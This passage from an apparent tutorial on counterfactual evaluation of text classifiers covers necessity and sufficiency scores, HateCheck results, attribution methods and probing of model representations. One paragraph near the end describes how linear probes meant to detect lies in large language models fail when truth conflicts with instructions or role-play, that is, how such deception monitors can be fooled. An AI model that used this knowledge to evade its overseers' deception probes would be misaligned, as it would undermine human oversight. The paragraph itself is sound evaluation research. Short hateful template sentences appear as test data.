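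A second remedy is to replace the removed text with real text. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* replaces the premise with one from a randomly chosen example. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so the correct label is "neutral". The test uses only pairs that the model had labelled as entailment or contradiction, tries five random premises for each hypothesis, and counts how often the model changes its answer. The researchers checked 50 new combinations from each of their ten datasets by hand, and the old answer was wrong in 92% to 100% of them. When GPT-3 received more worked examples in its prompt, its accuracy improved but it changed its answer less often, a decline that accuracy alone would not show.

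Each sentence in this test is natural, but the pair may not be. If the premise is about a barking dog and the hypothesis is about men shuffling, a model could pass just by noticing that the topics differ. It might still rely on cues in the hypothesis when the topics match. Srikanth and Rudinger's hand-edited premises are therefore a harder test, but they take much longer to write.

A third remedy is a control that damages the text equally, such as deleting a random short word instead of the pronoun. The noise test has a control like this because it replaces edited words in one condition and unedited words in the other, but the two sets differ greatly in size. Replacing equal numbers of words would make the comparison fairer. Tests of necessity and sufficiency often fill the gaps with fluent text, which avoids much of the damage.

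For the running example, the simplest solution is to replace the pronoun with a neutral subject. An evaluator can give an existing gender classifier "The worker comforted the patients and adjusted their pillows" and "The worker stripped the engine and replaced the gasket". Both are ordinary sentences, and any effect of "The worker" is present in both. A large difference in the log-odds is then good evidence that the classifier uses the context when there is no pronoun. It may use the context much less when there is one, so the evaluator should compare this difference with the differences between the same two contexts when both start with "She" and when both start with "He".

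## Measuring whether a word is necessary or sufficient

A word is necessary to a classifier's answer if changing the word changes the answer, and sufficient if the word produces that answer whatever surrounds it. Most explanation methods give each word a single importance score, which mixes the two. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) scored them separately and tested this on hate speech classifiers. The distinction matters there because a classifier that relies on identity words will flag harmless remarks about Muslims, while one that relies on hostile language will flag complaints about food.

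### Why a single score falls short

Four simple rules would all label "I hate women" as hateful. They treat similar sentences differently:

| Rule: a text is hateful if it contains | "I hate oranges" | "I like women" | Necessity of "women" | Sufficiency of "women" | Shapley value of "women" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both "hate" and "women" | not hateful | not hateful | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "hate" | hateful | not hateful | 0 | 0 | 0 |
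| "women" | not hateful | hateful | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "hate" or "women" | hateful | hateful | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In this table, necessity is 1 if changing "women" to "oranges" changes the label, and sufficiency is 1 if changing "hate" to "like" leaves the label unchanged. The Shapley value, a measure of importance from game theory, is the effect of replacing "oranges" with "women", averaged over the cases where the preceding word is "hate" and where it is "like".

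The first rule classifies all these sentences correctly, while the last misclassifies both of the harmless ones. But "women" has the same Shapley value under both rules, so an evaluator cannot tell from that value which rule the classifier follows.

Joshi and colleagues used "necessary" and "sufficient" to describe how a word relates to the correct label. Here the terms describe how a word relates to the classifier's answer, right or wrong. In "She comforted the patients", the word "She" is both necessary and sufficient for a good gender classifier, but neither for a good occupation classifier.

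### The definitions

Let x be a text in which word i is a, and let y be the label that the classifier f gives it. Let c be a text from the neighbourhood of x, meaning a collection of similar texts. Write a′ for a different word, y′ for the other label, and c[i←a′] for the text c with a′ put in position i. Balkır and colleagues define

necessity = P( f(c[i←a′]) = y′, given that c contains a at position i and f(c) = y ),

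sufficiency = P( f(c[i←a]) = y, given that c contains a′ at position i and f(c) = y′ ).

To calculate the necessity of "women", one replaces the word in hateful texts that contain it, such as "I hate women". A good classifier changes its answer if the replacement is "oranges", but not if it is "Muslims", because the new sentence is also hateful. Necessity therefore depends on which replacements are allowed.

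Measuring sufficiency starts with similar texts that lack "women" and are not hateful, such as "I hate oranges". Inserting "women" turns this into "I hate women", which is hateful, so it counts towards the word's sufficiency even though the hostile verb was already there. "I like oranges" becomes "I like women", which is not hateful, so it counts against. Unless most of the similar texts have lost their hostile context, the score does not show whether a mere mention of the word triggers the classifier.

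"Sufficiency" often also refers to the change in a classifier's confidence when the text is reduced to a few selected words, as in an edit-only test. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) found that this measure captures the influence of the words left out, and that high or low values mean little in absolute terms.

### Estimating the two scores

Balkır and colleagues estimated the scores in four steps, and their method needs nothing from the classifier except its labels.

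1. Mask random subsets of the words. For the necessity of "women" every subset includes it, giving "I hate ___" or "I ___". For its sufficiency every subset leaves it out, giving "I ___ women" or "___ women".
2. Have a language model fill each gap with one to seven words or word pieces. The filler was GPT-2 after further training on 130,430 harmless texts from Twitter, Reddit, Wikipedia discussions and news comments.
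3. Run the classifier on every new text.
4. Average the results. For necessity, a text with k masked words gets a weight proportional to 1/k, so changing one word counts for more than changing five. For sufficiency, a text of n words gets the weight 1/(n − k), so it counts most when few original words are left. The sufficiency score also subtracts a baseline prediction. Otherwise a classifier that called everything hateful would give every word a sufficiency of 1.

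The filler was trained only on harmless text because a model trained on all kinds of comments might complete "___ women" with abuse, which often accompanies the word in its training data. The classifier would then be right to flag the result, and "women" would look sufficient even though the added abuse was the real cause. Balkır and colleagues also rejected BERT as a filler because it predicts a masked word correctly about half the time. Many of the texts would therefore have stayed the same, and predictable words would have seemed unimportant.

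This design works only when there is a neutral class. It explains why a classifier labeled a text hateful, but not why the classifier labeled a text harmless.

#### Differences from the definitions

The procedure does not check whether the conditions after "given that" in the definitions hold. To measure sufficiency, it keeps "women" in place, changes the text around it, and relies on the filler to make that text harmless. It also changes several words at once, because testing each word separately would take too long. One new text can then be used to test several words, but words that have no effect are credited with part of the effect of the others.

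The estimated scores can be well above zero even when they should be zero. For example, if a rule flags any text containing "hate", the necessity of "women" should be zero. Four subsets of the words in "I hate women" include "women", and replacing them with harmless fillers might give "I hate oranges", "We hate oranges", "I like oranges" and "We like oranges", with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3. Only the last two texts change the label, so the estimated necessity is (1/2 + 1/3)/(1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3), or 0.36. Under the correct rule, which requires both "hate" and "women", the estimated sufficiency of "women" is 0.25 instead of zero. An evaluator should therefore compare an identity word's scores with those of plainly irrelevant words in the same sentence, instead of with zero.

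Changing several words together helps when words are redundant. In "This movie is excellent and marvelous", neither adjective is necessary, because the other still expresses praise. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations*, measured this effect in Kindle reviews. The average effect of a positive word on the label was 0.547 when the rest of the review had equal numbers of positive and negative words, but 0.239 when it had three more positive words than negative ones. A method that removes words with small effects could therefore wrongly discard "excellent" as a spurious cue.

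Cheng and colleagues instead estimate both scores from two probabilities. If p₁ is the probability of a positive label with the word and p₀ the probability without it, then

necessity = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ and sufficiency = (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀).

Suppose "excellent" raises the probability of a positive label from 0.90 to 0.95. Its effect and its necessity are both only about 0.05, but its sufficiency is 0.5, because adding it makes half of the otherwise negative cases positive. The formulas assume that a word never makes a positive label more likely in some sentences and less likely in others, which is reasonable for "excellent" but not for "not". They also describe labels in a dataset, so using them to measure a classifier's reliance on a word would mean replacing those labels with the classifier's predictions.

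### HateCheck

To find out whether the scores reveal real faults, Balkır and colleagues used texts that would expose those faults, taken from the test suite in *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020). The suite contains 3,728 short English texts in 29 tests. Röttger and colleagues chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests cover kinds of hateful expression, and the other eleven contain harmless or merely rude texts with similar wording.

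Most of the texts come from templates such as "I hate [IDENTITY]", filled in with each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators judged every text. At least four agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of them, and the researchers removed the rest, along with every other text made from the same templates.

HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one, so "You make me sick", "Artists are parasites to our society" and "I really can't stand cauliflower" are not hateful. Flagging these texts as hateful suggests that a classifier relies too much on hostile context, while flagging "I love [IDENTITY]" suggests that it relies too much on the identity word. One BERT classifier from 2020 had both problems, with 20.6% accuracy on neutral mentions of groups and 27.7%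 on abuse of individuals. As with contrast sets, passing these tests is weaker evidence about a classifier than failing them.

### Six classifiers compared

Balkır and colleagues trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets, two of tweets and one of Reddit posts. For each dataset, they trained one classifier to detect only hate speech and the other to detect any abuse. They scored the words "women" and "Muslims" in 120 openly hateful HateCheck texts, 60 about each group, skipping any that the classifier had missed. They then measured how often each classifier flagged texts labeled non-hateful in HateCheck. In the table, the first number in each pair is for women and the second for Muslims.

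| Classifier | Necessity | Sufficiency | Flags neutral or positive mentions | Flags abuse of unprotected groups / individuals / objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta2018-hate | 0.82, 0.89 | 0.29, 0.81 | 2%, 78% | 19% / 15% / 5% |
| Founta2018-abuse | 0.54, 0.65 | 0.34, 0.82 | 2%, 78% | 45% / 72% / 37% |
| Davidson2017-hate | 0.58, 0.91 | 0.21, 0.74 | 2%, 78% | 37% / 18% / 2% |
| Davidson2017-abuse | 0.82, 0.83 | 0.43, 0.41 | 31%, 22% | 26% / 28% / 14% |
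| Vidgen2021-hate | 0.96, 0.97 | 0.71, 0.88 | 36%, 82% | 2% / 0% / 0% |
| Vidgen2021-abuse | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.64, 0.88 | 42%, 96% | 40% / 61% / 0% |

The first row shows why it helps to have both scores. For Founta2018-hate, "women" and "Muslims" were about equally necessary, but "Muslims" was far more sufficient. The classifier flagged 35 of 45 neutral or positive texts about Muslims, compared with one of 45 about women.

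The scores for a single sentence show the same thing in more detail. In "These women disgust me so much", the necessity of "women" was 0.99 and that of "disgust" 0.96, so the classifier depended on both. With "Muslims" in the same sentence, the necessity of "disgust" fell to 0.20 and the sufficiency of "Muslims" was 1. The hostile verb hardly mattered any more. (In the first sentence "so" and "much" also scored about 0.5 for necessity, perhaps because of the shared credit described above.)

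Classifiers with lower necessity tended to raise more false alarms about other targets. Founta2018-abuse had the lowest necessity for both groups and flagged 37% of the texts about objects, which shows clear over-reliance on hostile context. Vidgen2021-hate had the highest necessity and flagged almost none of the abuse aimed at other targets. But an abuse classifier is correct to flag "You make me sick", so for the three abuse classifiers, only the flagged texts about objects are plainly errors. The comparison is fairer among the three hate classifiers, where lower average necessity also went with more false alarms about unprotected groups and individuals.

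Neither necessity nor sufficiency scores predict a classifier's error rate. Vidgen2021-abuse and Davidson2017-abuse had nearly identical necessity scores, but one flagged 61% of abuse aimed at individuals and the other flagged 28%. Sufficiency was similar for "women" (0.71) and "Muslims" (0.74), but the false positive rate on neutral and positive mentions was 36% for "women" and 78% for "Muslims".

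The match between sufficiency and false alarms also follows partly from how the method measures sufficiency. It keeps the identity word and writes harmless text around it, which produces sentences much like the neutral ones in HateCheck. The match confirms that the procedure works as intended, but it is not independent evidence. The procedure's advantage is that researchers can apply it to any word in any flagged text without first writing a test for that word.

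### Where SHAP and LIME missed the differences

Balkır and colleagues also scored the identity words with SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for estimating how much each word contributes to a prediction. SHAP estimates Shapley values. LIME removes random words, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs, and uses that model's weights as importance scores.

| Classifier and group | SHAP | LIME | Necessity | Sufficiency | Flags neutral or positive mentions |
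|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta2018-abuse, Muslims | 0.39 | 0.042 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson2017-abuse, Muslims | 0.37 | −0.032 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Davidson2017-hate, Muslims | 0.89 | −0.002 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Founta2018-abuse, women | −0.07 | 0.011 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 2% |
| Vidgen2021-hate, women | 0.89 | 0.012 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 36% |

SHAP gave "Muslims" almost the same score in the first two classifiers, although one flagged harmless mentions much more often. The word was more sufficient in one and more necessary in the other, a difference that a single score can't show, as with the rules in the first table. LIME scored "Muslims" near zero in Davidson2017-hate, even though that classifier flagged 78% of harmless mentions. LIME also gave "women" almost the same score in the last two rows, where the classifiers made opposite kinds of mistakes.

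SHAP was still useful, however. Across all twelve combinations of classifier and group, the rank correlation between the published average scores and false alarms on neutral and positive mentions is 0.98 for sufficiency, 0.79 for SHAP and 0.60 for LIME. Sufficiency had the built-in advantage already mentioned, and twelve points from six related classifiers are a small sample.

### Templates, fillers and cost

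The 120 scored texts are short and openly hateful, concern two groups, and were built from only 60 templates. Each classifier comes from a single training run. Longer comments with several hostile phrases would be a harder test of the method, because more of their words would be redundant.

The filled-in text varied in quality and got worse as the number of gaps grew. For "I hate [IDENTITY]", the filler produced "I hate surprises", which is a good test of whether the target matters. It also produced "This is a subreddit I hate", which changes the word order too. For another template, it added a negation. These extra changes make the result harder to interpret, but an evaluator can spot them by reading the generated texts. Changes are harder to inspect with methods that work on a model's internal numbers.

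Generating 66,120 texts for the 120 cases took about six hours on an ordinary quad-core processor, though the same texts could be used for all six classifiers. Replacing words with BERT's mask symbol is faster. When Balkır and colleagues tried it, sufficiency barely changed but necessity fell, in one case from 0.54 to 0.19. The broad pattern across classifiers stayed the same, so masking may be good enough for choosing which texts to put through the full procedure.

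Today's language models write much better fillers than GPT-2. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill the gaps for a variant of LIME, with only 20 new texts per original. But the model was told to preserve the predicted label in half of these texts. For a hateful comment, this encourages the model to write more hateful text, which Balkır and colleagues had taken care to exclude. To measure sufficiency, an evaluator should ask for harmless fillers and check that they are harmless.

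### Results for newer language models

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) applied both scores to eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models or settings. In one task, the model recommended a financial adviser for an invented client described by 18 details, then named the three details that had influenced it most. The researchers measured necessity by changing one detail, and sufficiency by keeping one and marking the other 17 as unknown. Among the details a model named, the rankings by necessity and by sufficiency correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model, so the distinction still matters for current models.

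The models' own explanations were a poor substitute for these measurements. In 57.6% of the recommendations, some detail that the model had not named was more necessary than the least necessary detail it had named. The scores also depended heavily on the replacement, so a necessity score means little unless the evaluator also reports what replaced the word. In a second task, rating how risky a prompt was, the factor that a model named first had an average necessity of 0.71 when the researchers replaced the passage with one about a different risk, but only 0.31 when they replaced it with another passage about the same risk.

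On HateCheck, newer models seem more likely to over-rely on hostile context than on identity words. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested Llama 3 with several definitions of hate speech. On average, the model misjudged 62% of texts abusing individuals and 59% of those abusing unprotected groups, but only 8% of neutral mentions of protected groups and 15% of positive ones. Specialised detectors can still over-rely on identity words. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), Google's Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508.

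Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran HateCheck on four current Chinese models, and each scored above 95% in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and non-hateful texts). All four misclassified the same 26 texts, 24 of which were abuse aimed at individuals or unprotected targets. The prompt did not define hate speech, so the models may have applied a broader definition rather than misread the texts.

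The identity word still mattered in some cases. Wang and Song compared the seven groups on 325 hateful templates, changing only the group named in each. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 Preview treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but labeled the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Adding HateCheck's definition to the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not significantly reduce either gap.

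An apparent bias in the other direction mostly disappeared when Wang and Song used only the shared templates. GLM-5.3-Flash had wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful texts about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. But 8 of the 13 errors on texts about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On the shared templates, the excess was 3.6 points.

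### Testing attribution methods on planted shortcuts

Researchers often judge attribution methods by whether they highlight the words that people consider important. Mihaila and colleagues did this with only the texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. A method that correctly identifies reliance on a spurious cue scores worse on this test, as it does when attention and saliency are compared with human editing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends planting a shortcut instead, so that the evaluator knows what the classifier relies on.

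Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) developed this test in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* They enlarged a training set by 20% with texts in which an artificial word determined the label. The resulting classifiers were right at least 99.7% of the time on test texts where only the artificial word indicated the label, while classifiers trained on the original data scored 50%. An attribution method should therefore have ranked that word first, but some popular configurations failed to do so even with the simplest shortcuts. The methods also disagreed on ordinary text. For one film review, a gradient-based saliency method gave "eastwood" the highest score, and LIME gave it the lowest.

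Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more natural cue by linking actors' names to positive or negative film reviews. GPT-2's accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when they mentioned the actor linked to negative ones, even though only 0.3% of the training reviews contained planted names. LIME distinguished the planted names from random ones better than Integrated Gradients, a widely used gradient method, but needed 3,000 runs of the model for each text.

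Neither study tested necessity and sufficiency scores, but planted shortcuts would be a good way to test them. A word that determines the label by itself should score high on both. Bastings and colleagues also planted words that determined the label only when a second word was present. These should be necessary but not sufficient, a distinction that can't be represented by a single importance score.

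For hate speech classifiers, attribution methods can be checked against the effect of swapping identity words. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, compared 16 versions of common attribution methods with this effect, on classifiers ranging from BERT to Qwen3-8B. The best methods, including occlusion, identified individual biased predictions well. Occlusion removes a word and measures the change in the output, much like a necessity test on one word. On Qwen3-4B, a gradient method did best. Swapping racial terms changed the probability by an average of 5.0 percentage points in the half of 4,000 predictions where this method gave those terms the most weight, compared with 0.1 points in the other half.

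The same attribution methods were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Swapping the identity words in a validation set and measuring the change in probability worked better and often took less computation. Attribution scores are therefore more useful for finding suspicious texts for a single model than for comparing models.

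## Probing internal representations with edited pairs

Necessity scores and attribution methods relate the words of a text to a classifier's answer, while probes are used to examine the representations a language model computes in between. These representations are vectors, or long lists of numbers, and each layer computes new ones from those of the previous layer. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the text, such as the subject's gender, from these vectors alone.

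To train a probe, an evaluator runs a few thousand labelled sentences through the language model, stores one layer's vector h for each sentence, and fits a classifier to these vectors, usually a logistic regression. The language model does not change. The probe learns weights w and a constant b, and predicts "female" when w·h + b is positive. The weights define a direction in the space of representations, which researchers often treat as the model's "gender direction".

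If the probe does well on new sentences, the vectors contain information that predicts gender, but that information may come from the context. De-Arteaga and colleagues could predict gender from biographies without names or pronouns, and a probe can use the same cues, for example by predicting "female" for any sentence about comforting patients. Edited pairs help show whether the probe relies on context in this way. High accuracy also does not show that the model uses the information, because its later layers may not use it. Testing that requires changing the text or the representation and observing the model's output.

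### Changing grammatical gender in Spanish

*Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) tested probes by changing the grammatical gender of nouns in ordinary Spanish sentences. For example, "El programador talentoso escribió el código" ("The talented programmer wrote the code") becomes "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". The article and adjective change to agree with the new noun, but the second "el" stays because it belongs to "código".

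A word list can't be used to distinguish the two articles, so Amini and colleagues' program uses the sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. The program works down the tree from the top. Whenever it reaches a noun for a person or an animal, it copies the sentence, changes the noun's gender, and changes the endings of the articles and adjectives that depend on the noun to match. A similar procedure changes nouns from singular to plural. The gender edits leave out inanimate nouns such as "puente" (bridge) because each has only one gender, and changing it would mean choosing a different noun.

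The program does not adjust the meaning of the context, even when the result is odd. For example, it changes "La mujer dio a luz a 6 bebés" ("The woman gave birth to 6 babies") to "El hombre dio a luz a 6 bebés" ("The man gave birth to 6 babies"). Such a pair is usually unsuitable for testing a classifier's answers, but it is useful for testing a probe because the grammar and the context now indicate different genders. A native speaker judged 100 of the edits and found 73% correct (76% for gender and 70% for number), so the incorrect edits add noise to the results.

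#### The causal diagram

Amini and colleagues describe how gender can affect a representation with a diagram of six variables. U is the meaning that the writer wants to convey, G the gender of the noun, and L the noun's lemma, the dictionary form that "programador" and "programadora" share. Z is the context, meaning the lemmas and grammatical features of the rest of the sentence. F is the sentence as written and R the model's representation of it. The arrows run from cause to effect:

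U → G, U → L, U → Z, L → G

G, L and Z → F → R

Gender affects the representation through the written words. The two also correlate through the writer's meaning, because someone describing a birth will usually choose both a feminine noun and words about babies. The edit removes this second connection by setting G directly and leaving L and Z unchanged.

Let r(g, l, z) be the representation of a sentence with gender g, lemma l and context z. The effect of gender on one sentence is

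Δ(l, z) = r(masculine, l, z) − r(feminine, l, z),

and the average treatment effect is the mean of Δ(l, z) over the nouns and contexts of the language. Averaging the differences within edited pairs estimates it. A naive alternative is to subtract the average vector of the feminine sentences from that of the masculine ones. This also picks up differences in context, since the two groups of sentences are about different things.

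Amini and colleagues calculated the paired and naive estimates for a multilingual version of BERT on two collections of Spanish text. The paired estimates from the two collections pointed in similar directions, while the naive ones were less consistent. Another estimate, from 2,740 pairs of translated template sentences, pointed in a rather different direction, so results from templates may not carry over to ordinary text.

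The average effect also predicts part of what happens in individual sentences. When the researchers hid a word and changed the noun's gender, RoBERTa's probabilities for the hidden word changed. Adding the paired average to the original representation, without editing the text, reduced the gap to the edited sentence's probabilities by 59% to 86%, depending on the type of word. The naive average did nearly as well, at 54% to 78%, and slightly better for singular and plural. The choice between the two averages therefore mattered less here than for deciding what a probe had learned.

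#### Probes on ordinary and edited sentences

The researchers trained linear probes on representations from BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Some probes received the noun's vector, and others received a single vector for the whole sentence. On ordinary test sentences, the noun probes predicted gender almost perfectly, and the sentence probes were right more than 90% of the time. Accuracy fell in every condition when the test set also contained the edited sentences. The sentence probes dropped to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

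The 60% accuracy averages good results on the originals and poor results on the edits. If a probe classifies 90% of the originals correctly, and 60% of a test set that is half edits, it classifies only 30% of the edits correctly. By the formula for label-flipping pairs, it must have assigned the same gender to both versions in 60% to 80% of pairs.

Stereotyped context is one explanation, but a preference for "masculine" would have a similar effect. The training portion of the larger collection has 1,029 sentences with masculine nouns and 203 with feminine ones, so always answering "masculine" would score 84% on it but 50% on edited pairs. An accuracy just above 90% is therefore less impressive than it sounds, and evaluators should also report the score from always giving the most common answer.

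Amini and colleagues also trained probes on data that included the edited sentences. These probes did considerably better on the pairs but still fell well short of the ordinary probes' score on ordinary text. The sentence vectors seem to contain less accessible information about the noun's gender than one would expect from the 90% figure. The gap may also arise because a sentence can mention several people, and a single vector does not indicate which of them the label is about.

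### Why probes rely on correlated features

A probe for gender may use the context even when the representation contains a clear signal of gender. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for a favourable case, in which the representation keeps the gender feature separate from the context features and the gender feature alone can classify every example correctly.

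Suppose that each vector has just two numbers, one for gender and one for how much the text is about care. The values are invented:

| Subject | Gender feature | Care feature |
|---|---|---|
| First woman | 1 | 1 |
| Second woman | 3 | −1 |
| First man | −1 | −1 |
| Second man | −3 | 1 |

A probe that uses only the gender feature classifies all four examples correctly, and its margin, the distance from its boundary to the closest examples, is 1. A probe that adds the two features also classifies all four correctly. The sum is 2 for both women and −2 for both men, so every example is 2/√2, or about 1.41, from the boundary. Many training methods tend to find the boundary with the larger margin, and logistic regression approaches it if training continues long enough. Training therefore tends to produce the probe that adds the features, which labels a man with a gender feature of −1 and a care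 feature of 2 "female".

For this to happen, the care feature only has to predict gender for the examples closest to the boundary of the gender-only probe, not in general. The proof covers linear classifiers on fixed representations, but real representations are usually messier, which makes probes even more likely to use context.

Kumar and colleagues propose a score for how much this matters in practice. For a gender probe, the evaluator measures accuracy on people who break the pattern, such as male nurses and female physicians, and compares it with the accuracy of a "clean" probe on the same people. The clean probe is trained only on people who share one occupation, so occupation cannot indicate gender. The score is the absolute value of one minus the ratio of the ordinary probe's accuracy to the clean probe's. If the ordinary probe classifies 60% of these people correctly and the clean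 one 80%, the score is 0.25.

#### Deliberately misaligned probes

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well a probe can perform without learning its concept. They used ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 concepts such as "horse". For each concept, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. For "horse", they then collected 50 images without a horse that the probe had wrongly labelled "horse", and trained a second probe to distinguish these from other images without horses.

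The second probe was trained without any images of horses, so it could only learn things that tend to accompany horses. On new images, half of which contained the concept, such misaligned probes were right 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The misaligned probes achieved about three quarters of the ordinary probes' improvement over chance.

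The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. For comparison, the similarity between the probes for "sink" and "toilet" was 0.44. Part of the 0.62 results from the design, because the second probe was trained on images selected using the ordinary probe. The 74% is stronger evidence because it comes from images selected without either probe.

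The same comparison should work for text. An evaluator could collect sentences about men that a gender probe labels "female" and train a second probe to distinguish these sentences from other sentences about men. If the second probe predicts gender almost as well as the first on ordinary sentences, the first probe's accuracy is poor evidence that it detects gender.

### Tests on large language models

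In newer models, a probe's score still depends heavily on the test sentences. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) probed six models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-7B, for gender, race, religion and age. They measured the probability that a probe ranks a random text about one group above a random text about the other. On matched pairs with explicit words such as "man" and "woman", the probability was 1.000 for every model and attribute. When only 30% of the texts contained such a word and the rest had random labels, it was between 0.67 and 0.73.

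The second result is close to the best possible. If explicit words appear in a share α of the texts, a perfect probe ranks two texts correctly whenever at least one contains such a word, and half the time when neither does. Its expected score is 1 − (1 − α)²/2, which is 0.755 for α = 0.3. A score of 0.70 therefore does not mean that the model represents gender weakly. A score of 1.000 is not very informative, because every model achieved it. Hai and Li advise against using accuracy on matched pairs to rank models.

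These scores are much higher than those of Amini's sentence probes, but the tests differ. Hai and Li trained on matched pairs built from templates and averaged the vectors of all the words, including the gendered one. When a language model paraphrased the templates, the measured distance between the two groups fell by about half, but the ranking scores stayed at 0.984 or above.

Hai and Li's most relevant test for stereotypes used 160 sentences about 16 occupations, with no explicit sign of gender. They applied the gender probe, trained only on the explicit pairs, and compared its scores with American labour statistics on which gender dominates each occupation. The probe ranked a sentence about a female-dominated job above one about a male-dominated job with a probability that ranged across models from 0.69 to 0.87, the value for Qwen2.5-7B.

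Both halves of a matched pair have the same context, so stereotypes in the context could not help the probe classify its training data. The language models themselves must therefore represent stereotypically female occupations and explicitly female subjects in partly similar ways. Matched pairs can stop a probe from learning to use the context, but they cannot separate two properties that the model represents together. The exact size of the overlap is uncertain because there were only 16 occupations.

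The same weakness affects probes for lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing linear probes for truth or deception on Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models. The models answered factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In these data, the instructions alone reveal which answers are false. Many of the probes failed when the true and the false answer followed the same role-play instructions, so that only the answer differed.

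Von Klinski and colleagues built three datasets to test probes for truth when it conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the probe is applied to either "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, or "[11]", which is false but follows it. The other two set truth against the more probable answer and against the beliefs of the character the model is playing. Each of the eight existing probes failed at least one test. A new linear probe passed all three after training on elementary facts that included answers in conflict with instructions. The existing probes were also linear and differed mainly in their training data, which suggests that better training examples matter more than a more complex probe.

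### A short procedure for testing a probe

1. Write matched pairs in which only the target property changes, and balance the contexts. If a language model writes them, use the same prompt for both halves, as *What are They Thinking?* (2026) does to avoid giving away the label through style.
2. Train one probe on ordinary text and another on edited pairs. Keep all versions of a text in the same part of the data, so that no test context appears in training. Choose the layer on separate validation data. In Hai and Li's mixed texts the last layer was never the best, and choosing a better one gained up to six percentage points.
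3. Test both probes on new pairs. Report accuracy on each half, contrast consistency and the score of always giving the most common answer.
4. Calculate w·h + b for all four combinations of two pronouns and two contexts, to separate the pronoun's effect on the probe from that of the stereotype cues.
5. Score sentences without the target property, such as "The worker comforted the patients" and "The worker stripped the engine". If a probe trained on matched pairs gives them very different scores, the model's representations of gender and stereotype probably overlap.
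6. Swap the pronoun in the text and check whether the classifier's own output changes. Without this step, the probe shows only what information is available to the classifier.

### Editing the representation instead of the text

Editing a pronoun in a text can isolate its effect on a classifier's answer, but the edit changes many numbers in the classifier's internal representation, and the answer does not show which of them mattered. Some properties also have no obvious text edit, since nobody can say exactly how, for example, a tweet would read if its author had been of another gender. An evaluator can instead change the representation directly, run the rest of the classifier, and see whether the answer changes, but it is difficult to know what the altered numbers represent.

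#### Removing a direction

Null-space projection trains a probe and then removes from every vector the part that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − (w·h)w/|w|².

The procedure repeats with new probes until none can predict the property. In a technique called amnesic probing, researchers then measure the classifier's accuracy and treat a drop as evidence that the classifier had used the property.

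Kumar and colleagues object that the probe's direction may contain other information. In the invented example, the mixed probe gives equal weight to the gender feature x and the care feature y, so removing its direction changes the care feature from y to (y − x)/2. Suppose a woman has x = 3, a man has x = −3, and both have y = 1. An occupation classifier that used only the care feature would have treated them alike before the removal. Afterward, it receives −1 for the woman and 2 for the man, so the attempt to remove gender has made a fair classifier depend on it.

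To test this on real text, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers that could not have learned to use the unwanted property, because it had the same value throughout their training data. Removing it should have made no difference, but accuracy fell after enough removal steps. For a classifier that detected contradictions, where the unwanted property was negation, accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal. For two tweet classifiers, it fell below 60%. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that all of these classifiers had relied on the unwanted property.

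Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words, and sentence length was the unwanted property. The labels for number words and length agreed in 80% of the data. By the time accuracy began to fall, changing the length altered the classifier's probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal.

LEACE, a method from 2023, works without training a probe. It changes the vectors as little as possible while ensuring that no linear probe can predict the property better than a constant guess. For a property with two values, the direction it removes is the difference between the two groups' average vectors. This difference is Amini's naive estimate, so it also includes every average difference in context. If the women in a set of biographies are more often nurses, LEACE removes some information about nursing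 along with gender. Estimating the direction from matched pairs would avoid this source of error, but not the overlap that Hai and Li found in the models themselves.

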